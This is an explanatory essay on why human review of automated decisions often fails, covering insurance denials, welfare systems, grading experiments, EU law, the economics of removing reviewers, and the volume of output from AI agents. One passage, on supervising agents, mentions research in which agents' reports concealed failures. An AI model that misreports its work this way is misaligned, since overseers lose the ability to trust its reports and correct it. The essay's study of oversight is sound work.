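A court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The two sides were still taking testimony when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on August 24, which proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to apply for class-action status. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

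### Evidence that does not come from the system

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and the test confirmed the deficiency his doctor had suspected. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

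Journalists chose this case, so it doesn't show how often PxDx was wrong. But it does suggest that a decision can change when a reviewer considers why the patient needed the test, as the outside doctor did here. A comparison of codes leaves that reason out.

A reviewer who sees only the system's inputs and its answer can at best repeat the system's reasoning. If doctors using the care-management algorithm described earlier had seen only a patient's predicted cost and past bills, they could have checked that the two were consistent, but not discovered that the patient was sicker than the bills suggested.

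An explanation generated by the system may not help, because it may rest on the same mistake as the system's output. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. EDPS also warns that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may do little to clarify the unusual cases in which review matters most.

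People who supervise AI agents have too little time and too little independent evidence. An agent may ask its user to approve one step after another while producing plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A user who relies on such a report when approving work has no independent check on it.

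### Authority to overrule

Reviewers can have evidence of their own and still not use it, as happened in Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they could get. It used data such as age, education and work history, along with answers to a questionnaire. The advisers who interviewed the jobseekers could formally change the category.

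Official figures publicised by Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, showed that staff changed the computer's choice in only 0.58% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor attributes the weak oversight to excessive workloads, too little training and a lack of guidance on when to overrule the system. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

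A low override rate does not prove that review is nominal. If the algorithm put only 0.58% of people in the wrong category, the advisers could have corrected every mistake, but if it misplaced 10%, they corrected at most 5.8% of the errors. Nobody could tell how many it misplaced, because there was no agreed correct category for each person. The reports about managers are therefore stronger evidence of nominal review than the override rate. Poland abandoned the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018, on grounds unrelated to how often the categories were wrong, that the rules on jobseekers' data belonged in an act of parliament rather than a ministerial regulation.

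Sometimes even experts appointed to advise on a system cannot change it. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

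### Consequences for the reviewer

A reviewer may have the authority to overrule a system and still find it safer to agree. Suppose a clerk has examined a case and thinks there is a probability *q* that the system is wrong. Let *A* be what it costs the clerk personally to approve a wrong output, *O* what it costs to overrule a correct one, and *k* the cost of the paperwork for an override. Overruling is better for the clerk only if:

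q × A > (1 − q) × O + k

This can be rearranged as:

q > (O + k) / (A + O)

The amounts in the table are invented and represent blame, lost time and damage to the clerk's career.

| Cost of a wrong approval (*A*) | Cost of a wrong override (*O*) | Paperwork (*k*) | How likely the system must be to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $0 | Over 50% |
| $100 | $100 | $20 | Over 60% |
| $100 | $400 | $20 | Over 84% |
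| $0 | $100 | $20 | Overruling never pays |

In the third row, a clerk who is 80% sure the system is wrong will still approve its output. An employer can create this imbalance without intending to. If an override requires a written justification and an approval takes one click, *k* is above zero. The justification also carries the clerk's name, so a bad override is easy to trace to one person, whereas a clerk who approved a bad output can say the system recommended it. EDPS also notes that operators may hesitate to overrule a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct.

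Performance targets can also turn review into mere approval. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

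ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to deny claims. But a case count can discourage careful reading even if it doesn't reward denials, because a doctor who opens files gets through fewer cases.

Reviewers may also adopt their employer's aims without being given an explicit target. EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with about 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

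A reviewer can also be blamed for approving an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Raising the penalty for wrong approvals would not help in that situation, because a doctor with ten seconds per claim doesn't have time to find more errors.

### Reviewers who corrected faulty scores

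Human review can work under better conditions. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a model to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When someone calls the county's hotline, the model uses government records to give the family a risk score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score together with what the caller said and recommends whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

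For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. The screeners departed from the system's recommendation more often when the score was wrong, even when doing so required a supervisor's approval.

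These screeners had advantages that many other reviewers lack. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's history, so a score that was much too low could conflict with evidence they already had. They were also trained to make this decision without a model, and they considered other things besides the score. Polish advisers met the people they assessed, but some of their managers discouraged changes. Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject a denial but, according to former employees, did not see the patient's records.

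The study does not show that every reviewer with these advantages will catch errors. It also does not prove that the screeners protected more children by moving closer to the correctly calculated score, because that score is only a prediction. The fault lay in the inputs, which screeners could compare with the family's records. They would have had more difficulty noticing a consistent error that the records shared, for example if the county held much more information about poor families because they use more public services. Each override protected one family from a wrong score, but somebody still had to find the fault to stop it from affecting other families.

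### An AI label on the same wrong grade

Reviewers with good evidence and full authority do not always correct errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one, so the proposed grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI, and each teacher then entered a grade.

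| Error in the proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, labelled as a colleague's | Average distance from the fair grade, labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points when the grade was too harsh, or 22% of the distance that remained when the grade came from a colleague. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient, though that estimate had a wide margin of error. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, the stated source of the advice made no significant difference to doctors' accuracy. The two studies suggest that an AI label sometimes, but not always, affects how people respond to errors.

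The AI label explained little of the error. When a grade attributed to a colleague was three points too low, teachers left an average of 1.4 points of the error uncorrected, even though they had the list of correct answers in front of them. Attributing the grade to a person instead of the AI would have removed only 0.3 points of the remaining error. The rest may be due to anchoring, or some teachers may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8.

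Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI grades because they saw the AI as competent, but the evidence is weak. Teachers answered the questions about competence after they had graded the exercise, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and it was hypothetical.

If reviewers correct an AI's generous mistakes as reliably as a colleague's, but its harsh mistakes less reliably, the review gives less protection to the people the AI treats too harshly. These could be students graded too low, or people wrongly refused money by an insurance or welfare office.

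### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

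Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee approve every output. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements don't specify how long a review should take.

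The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said that a person made the decision, and perhaps neither company would have had to explain it.

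The test in the judgment is how much influence the score has in practice, so a bank employee's formal sign-off is not decisive. But the judgment sets no figure for how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An applicant who sees only one decision would struggle to prove such a pattern.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many public services. The design must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,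 training and authority.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workloads and targets contribute to it. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator trying to prove that automation bias affected a decision would need to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

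Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to use language models critically, but wrong advice still misled them. A provider could presumably help users stay aware by putting a warning in the manual or on the screen, but that would not help a reviewer who lacks time, evidence or authority.

The 2025 EDPS paper, which does not interpret the law, recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. The organisation would then have to justify the system's accuracy without assuming that reviewers will catch its mistakes. This seems a sensible default, because an organisation that believes its reviewers catch errors can test those reviewers and show the results.

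### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can be harmful as well as ineffective. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries, many of which allow governments to use risky algorithms if a person oversees them. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do this, so the requirement offers little protection. But it makes the algorithms look safe, which helps agencies justify using systems they might otherwise have had to improve or abandon. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the employee who approved the decision.

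Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, using evidence from experiments. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The first part of his argument fits Cigna and Poland better than Allegheny County, where people did correct faulty scores. The second part depends on what agencies would do without oversight rules. If they would abandon faulty systems, the rules do harm by making those systems acceptable. If they would run the same systems without reviewers, even weak review could prevent some errors. There is little direct evidence about which is more common.

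There is better evidence that human review makes a system look fairer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) found that ordinary people consider legal proceedings less fair if a machine decides them. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 participants about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Overall, this fairness gap closed when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely examined it. It closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. A nominal review can therefore make a flawed process look legitimate, a danger the paper calls "human-washing". The study measured opinions about described procedures, so it did not test whether governments adopt worse algorithms as a result.

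Defenders of human review reply that it does more than catch errors. Many people want another person to consider their case before they lose money or freedom, and see this as a matter of dignity. A named reviewer also gives them someone to question and hold accountable. These are good reasons to have a reviewer who listens and can change the decision, but not to have one who only signs off. A sign-off may make people feel respected, but it misleads them if nobody considered their case. A reviewer without time or authority can take the blame for a decision but can't explain or correct it.

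This defence is strongest on appeals, which can bring in evidence that the first reviewer never saw, as van Terheyden's did. Cigna says its doctors reverse PxDx denials when they receive information showing that a test was necessary. ProPublica reported figures, cited by a congressional committee, for a different part of Cigna's business: requests for approval before treatment under Medicare Advantage plans. Customers appealed about one in five of those denials and won about 80% of the appeals, so about 16% of all the denials were reversed on appeal.

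But appeals help only people who file them, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. People with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, but if they aren't, at least 95% of wrongful denials will stand, however carefully Cigna reviews appeals.

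## The economics of removing the human reviewer

An employer whose reviewers approve nearly everything can give them more time, evidence and authority, or it can stop paying for review. Removing the reviewers is sometimes better for everyone, including the people whose cases the system decides. But the employer often can't measure the quantities the choice depends on.

### What a reviewer is worth per case

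Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *d* of these errors, and each catch prevents a loss *L*, so the average gain is *e* × *d* × *L* per case. In the other cases, a share 1 − *e*, the system is right. The reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of these correct outputs, and each wrong override causes a loss *M*. The review itself costs *c* per case. Compared with accepting every output unchecked, the reviewer's value per case is:

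V = e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × M − c

Losses from errors that the reviewer misses do not appear in the formula, because they occur with or without the reviewer.

The table applies it to an invented insurer. Any wrong decision costs $1,000, reviewers overturn 1% of correct outputs, and each review costs $8.

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Gain from caught errors | Loss from wrong overrides | Cost of review | Value per case |
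|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $25.00 | $9.50 | $8.00 | +$7.50 |
| 5% | 30% | $15.00 | $9.50 | $8.00 | −$2.50 |
| 2% | 50% | $10.00 | $9.80 | $8.00 | −$7.80 |
| 2% | 30% | $6.00 | $9.80 | $8.00 | −$11.80 |

With a million cases a year, the reviewers in the top row are worth $7.5 million and those in the bottom row waste $11.8 million. A better system or a worse catch rate can alone make the value negative. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers would have to catch 89% of errors to break even.

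The reviewers in the bottom row would do harm even if they worked for free, because their wrong overrides cost more than they save by catching errors. Something similar happened in the heart-sound experiment, where people advised by a system that was right 90% of the time were right only 81% of the time.

Review can be worth its cost even when the catch rate is low. If an uncaught error costs $10,000 and a wrong override still costs $1,000, the reviewers in the bottom row are worth $42.20 per case. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who misses most errors, but a shop that recommends shoes would not, because its errors cost far less.

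### Counting only the errors that people caught

To use the formula, an employer needs an error rate, and the easiest one to find is the share of outputs that reviewers corrected. That figure is too low. In the top row, the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and the reviewers catch 250. A manager who assumes that those 250 are all the errors will put the error rate at 2.5% and calculate:

V = 0.025 × 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.975 × 0.01 × $1,000 − $8 = −$5.25

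Removing the reviewers now seems to save $5.25 per case, when it would really cost $7.50.

The manager has applied the catch rate twice, since the 250 catches already exclude the errors that reviewers missed. The reviewers' current value is the 250 catches multiplied by $1,000 and divided by 10,000 cases, which gives the correct gain of $25 per case. But the manager also has to know which overrides were right, because these reviewers would also overturn 95 correct outputs, and an ordinary log lists all 345 overrides without separating them.

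Even a correct estimate of the current reviewers' value doesn't show what better review would be worth. The 250 errors they miss cost another $25 per case. Raising the catch rate to 80% would increase the reviewers' value from $7.50 to $22.50 per case, so the insurer could spend up to $15 more per case on the improvement. A manager who thinks the reviewers already catch every error has no reason to spend more on review.

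Data from real workplaces can be just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that an AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. A hospital that counted rejections as AI errors would conclude that the AI had become much more accurate. It may have, but the radiologists could also have learned which flags to trust, or stopped looking as hard at the flagged scans.

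Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled over the rollout, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality did not change. This is some evidence against a serious decline in care, but mortality is an insensitive measure because most of these patients will live or die for reasons unrelated to a single missed or falsely reported clot. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, a difference that an average catch rate for the whole hospital system would hide.

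### Losses that fall on other people

The formula gives the value to everyone affected. A firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers may count only the losses that it has to pay for. If it bears a share *s* of them, its own value per case is:

V for the firm = s × [e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × M] − c

In the top row, the reviewers prevent a net loss of $15.50 per case. A firm that bears 20% of the losses saves only $3.10 of this but pays the full $8 for the review, so it loses $4.90 per case. Removing the reviewers from a million cases would save the firm $4.9 million and cost other people $12.4 million. The firm would need to bear about 52% of the losses to break even on the review.

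The firm's share of the loss can also depend on the type of mistake. An insurer bears the whole loss when it pays a fraudulent claim, but when it refuses an honest one, most of the loss falls on the claimant. Suppose the insurer bears 20% of the loss from refusing an honest claim, and everything else is as in the top row.

| What the reviewer checks | Value to the insurer | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
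| Claims that the system would pay | +$15.10 | +$7.50 |
| Claims that the system would refuse | −$12.50 | +$7.50 |

This insurer would keep the reviewers who stop it from paying too much and remove those who stop it from paying too little, though both do equally good work. A law requiring a person to review refusals, like those in many American states for refusals on medical grounds, prevents the insurer from removing the second group entirely, but it can still make each review as cheap as possible.

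Complaints, lawsuits and lost customers increase the firm's share of the losses from an error, but they depend on someone noticing the error and tracing it to the firm. A firm therefore tends to bear a smaller share of the harm from subtle errors than from obvious ones, so it has less financial reason to pay for review where errors are hard to see.

### How weak review leads to its own removal

A cut to review that looks reasonable can lead to further cuts. Suppose the insurer in the top row gives its reviewers more files, which lowers the cost of a review from $8 to $5 and the catch rate from 50% to 30%. Review is still worth 50 cents per case, but the reviewers now catch 150 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 250. The system seems to have improved if a manager watches only the corrections.

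The manager puts the error rate at 1.5%, calculates that review loses $10.35 per case, and removes the reviewers. Nobody records errors after that, so the recorded number falls to zero. The system is still wrong in 5% of cases, and if an update raises that to 6%, the people most likely to notice will be gone. The software teams in the monitoring study that relied on colleagues to spot wrong outputs would lose their main source of information if they did the same.

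The insurer can avoid this by treating correcting errors and measuring them as separate jobs. In the bottom row of the first table, removing the reviewers is the right decision, and at 10,000 decisions a day it saves $118,000 a day. But a subtle fault like the one in the earlier comparison, with 50 extra errors a day for two years, would cost $36.5 million.

Reviewing a random 5% of cases would cost the insurer about $4.3 million over the same two years. The reviewers normally catch about 90 errors a month in a sample of that size, and the fault would add about 22 more. The increase would be distinguishable from chance variation after about two months, by which time the fault would have cost $3 million. On these figures, the review is worth its cost if the chance of such a fault in two years is above about 13%.

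Some researchers suggest varying the amount of supervision with recent experience. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an AI agent whose errors come in clusters, because a false statement early in a task can mislead the agent later. In their model, the rate of errors at any moment is a baseline plus a contribution from each past error, which fades with time:

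current error rate = baseline + sum of the fading effects of past errors

Taking earlier errors into account improved predictions of later ones in records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks, though the coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 errors. In simulated projects, a policy that switched between human and AI control did better than keeping either one in control throughout.

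This approach depends on the supervisor seeing errors soon after they happen. An agent that makes the same unnoticed mistake in every task would appear to have a clean record, so the policy would leave it in control. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that late detection could let errors accumulate and may make sustained supervision more valuable.

### Readers who add little

The best evidence for removing reviewers comes from radiology. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Economists call this automation neglect, and it is close to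 the opposite of automation bias.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as if it were independent of their own, though both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

An invented example shows how a human reviewer can lower accuracy. An AI is right in 90% of cases. A radiologist who reviews its answers corrects 40% of its errors but also overturns 6% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the radiologist fixes 40 mistakes and makes 54 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%. The hospital would get more accurate results without the review, and would also save on the radiologist's salary.

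But giving radiologists the patient's medical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses in the same experiment. This suggests hospitals should keep radiologists on the cases where they have such information. It also means the result may not apply to a reviewer such as the Allegheny County call screener, who has information from the call that the model lacks.

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested using only one for some mammograms. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the normal process or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*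 describes. Sánchez gives the final results.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. These are cancers found between screenings, including those that the earlier screening missed. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse.

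MASAI counted interval cancers, which makes it much stronger evidence than a study of how often radiologists agree with an AI. If the AI consistently gave low scores to some type of cancer, and the single reader missed it too, some of those women would have come back with symptoms. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48). The AI could still be missing a rare type of tumour without this being noticeable among the group's roughly 80 interval cancers, and a slow-growing cancer might not have appeared yet.

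Experts differ somewhat on what the extra cancers found at screening mean for patients. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The first interpretation is plausible, but only longer follow-up can confirm it.

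MASAI removed the second reader from most mammograms but kept the first reader on all of them. The first reader may still matter a great deal. In a Norwegian dataset, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A programme that used the AI alone for women with lower scores would have missed the other 12.9%. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5%, so the case for keeping the first reader may weaken with each version.

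Some systems already work without a human reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial of software that checks people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist looking at the result. Among 900 people, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance for American approval. At that sensitivity, it would miss about one in eight people with the disease. That is worse than a perfect specialist would do, but better than no examination, which is the alternative for many patients.

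### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud by people receiving benefits. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If no satisfactory answer arrived within about ten days, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take wages and tax refunds to collect it.

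The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. It first reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. When it finished a larger review in 2017, it had reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

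These percentages are shares of the people accused of fraud, not of all claims, most of which the system never flagged. They are the right figures for deciding whether to review accusations. With an error rate of 85% and the insurer's costs given earlier, a reviewer who caught only one error in ten would still be worth about $75 per case.

The lower error rate in the second row suggests that staff prevented some false accusations. But they may also have handled different kinds of cases, so the 41-percentage-point gap does not measure the share of errors they caught. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, and having an employee somewhere in the process clearly did not prevent enough errors.

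MiDAS also shows that an organisation can gain from errors that harm other people. False accusations brought the agency money in the short term, through repayments and penalties, while the accused lost wages and in some cases their homes. In October 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action that began in 2015. That would average about $450 for each of the 44,000 reversed findings, although the settlement covered only some of them and the state had separately refunded money it had collected.

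The Swedish and Michigan decisions differed mainly in what the organisations knew. The Swedish trial's organisers measured errors with and without the second reader, kept one reader on every case, and followed the women afterwards. Michigan learned its error rate only after the system had been making findings for almost two years. A pilot that checked 100 automatic accusations by hand would have found dozens of false ones in a week or two.

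### When checking costs more than producing

Reviewing a system's output is not worthwhile if the review costs more than the output is worth, even when 2% of outputs contain errors. Language models have made this problem more common, because they can write in seconds what takes a person an hour to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the ability to check work will replace the ability to produce it as the main limit on economic growth.

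Their argument compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of checking it depends on people:

cost of checking = wage × time until the truth is known / experience of the checker

A firm automates a task if that is cheaper than paying a person, and it checks the result if checking costs less than it is willing to spend. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". As computing gets cheaper, more tasks enter this zone, and firms that do not bear the full cost of errors have a reason to automate them anyway. In their model, a firm that bears none of that cost makes no effort to check.

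Automation can also reduce the supply of people able to check its output. In the paper's model, experience comes from doing routine work or from deliberate practice, and it fades over time. If routine work falls by 60% and nobody adds deliberate practice, the stock of experience eventually falls by 60%, and checking becomes two and a half times as expensive. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop", because routine work is how junior staff learn.

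Catalini and colleagues give a coherent account of how checking could become the main limit, but they do not estimate its quantities from data for any industry, so they do not show when this would happen or how severe the limit would be. Some of their assumptions are also doubtful. One is that the cost of checking rises in proportion to the time until the truth is known, which would make checking a one-year loan cost about 500,000 times as much as checking a program that fails within a minute. They justify this by saying that the checker stays responsible for the whole period. But a lender can check an applicant's payslips in half an hour, which would catch many errors long before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay.

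Using a second AI as the checker would lower the cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may be wrong in the same cases as the first. Judging by the formula for a reviewer's value, this risk calls for caution but does not seem a good reason to reject AI checkers. Suppose an AI checker costs 10 cents per case and catches 90% of the errors in a test, but only 36% of the errors that the working system makes, because the two models get many of the same cases wrong. With an error rate of 5% and the same wrong overrides as before, the checker is worth $8.40 per case, slightly more than the human reviewer who caught half the errors.

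If the firm believes the test result, it would expect 0.5% of outputs to contain an uncaught error when the real figure is 3.2%, and it might then remove the people who could have found the remaining errors. Those errors would be the consistent ones that both models make.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the AI company's researchers, reports that in August 2026 agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything those agents wrote would take non-technical staff half their working week.

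The figures vary greatly by department. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists them, along with the study's assumptions of 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words per minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
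| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the output, and even reading for all 168 hours of the week would not be enough. But nobody needs to read all of it, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate work, and an engineer can test a finished program without reading every step that led to it. On the other hand, 250 words per minute is a reading speed, and checking a contract or a calculation takes longer. Engineers therefore cannot review everything, but these figures don't establish how much they need to review.

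According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is some encouraging evidence about quality, but people usually revert code only after noticing a problem. If they read agents' code less carefully, they could revert it equally often even though it contained more errors.

Employees have responded to the volume by spending more time managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. A manager who looks only at that figure will see an expensive delay, and the obvious way to shorten it is to let agents continue without approval.

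Hiring has changed in the direction that Catalini and colleagues predict. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes reduced hiring, but few layoffs. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Such a shortage would take years to show, and neither study measures whether anyone has become worse at checking. Companies that buy Claude, and especially Anthropic itself, are unlikely to be typical employers.

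### Insuring errors that happen together

A firm that removes its reviewers can buy insurance against the errors they would have caught. This works well for ordinary mistakes, because firms have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects about ten losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will have more than 20 losses in fewer than one year in 500.

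Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that the model develops a fault that affects all of them. The insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Premiums of $10 million a year would not come close to covering that loss, and adding more customers who use the same model would only increase it.

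Insurers have started to limit their exposure to claims arising from AI. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley and other large American insurers sought regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude such claims, and W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion would cover almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake.

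Other insurers see an opportunity to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than it did initially. These policies cover only measured deterioration, so they don't cover an error that was present from the start, which a drift test would also miss.

Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini expects the most successful companies to be those that understand these risks well enough to take them on, a business he calls "liability as a service". In their paper, Catalini and colleagues say that insurers first need standard incident reports and records of what AI systems did, because they can't price a risk without knowing how often things go wrong. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of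 the most capable systems.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the case for keeping reviewers. If every customer pays the same premium, a firm that removes its reviewers passes the extra losses to the insurer and has even less reason to check. If the insurer charges less to firms that can prove a high catch rate, the savings cover part of the cost of review. If the policy excludes these losses, the firm bears them itself, which should make it more careful, as long as it has enough money to pay. When a small uninsured company causes more harm than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt, and the people it harmed bear the remaining losses.

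## Methods for finding hidden errors and keeping review effective

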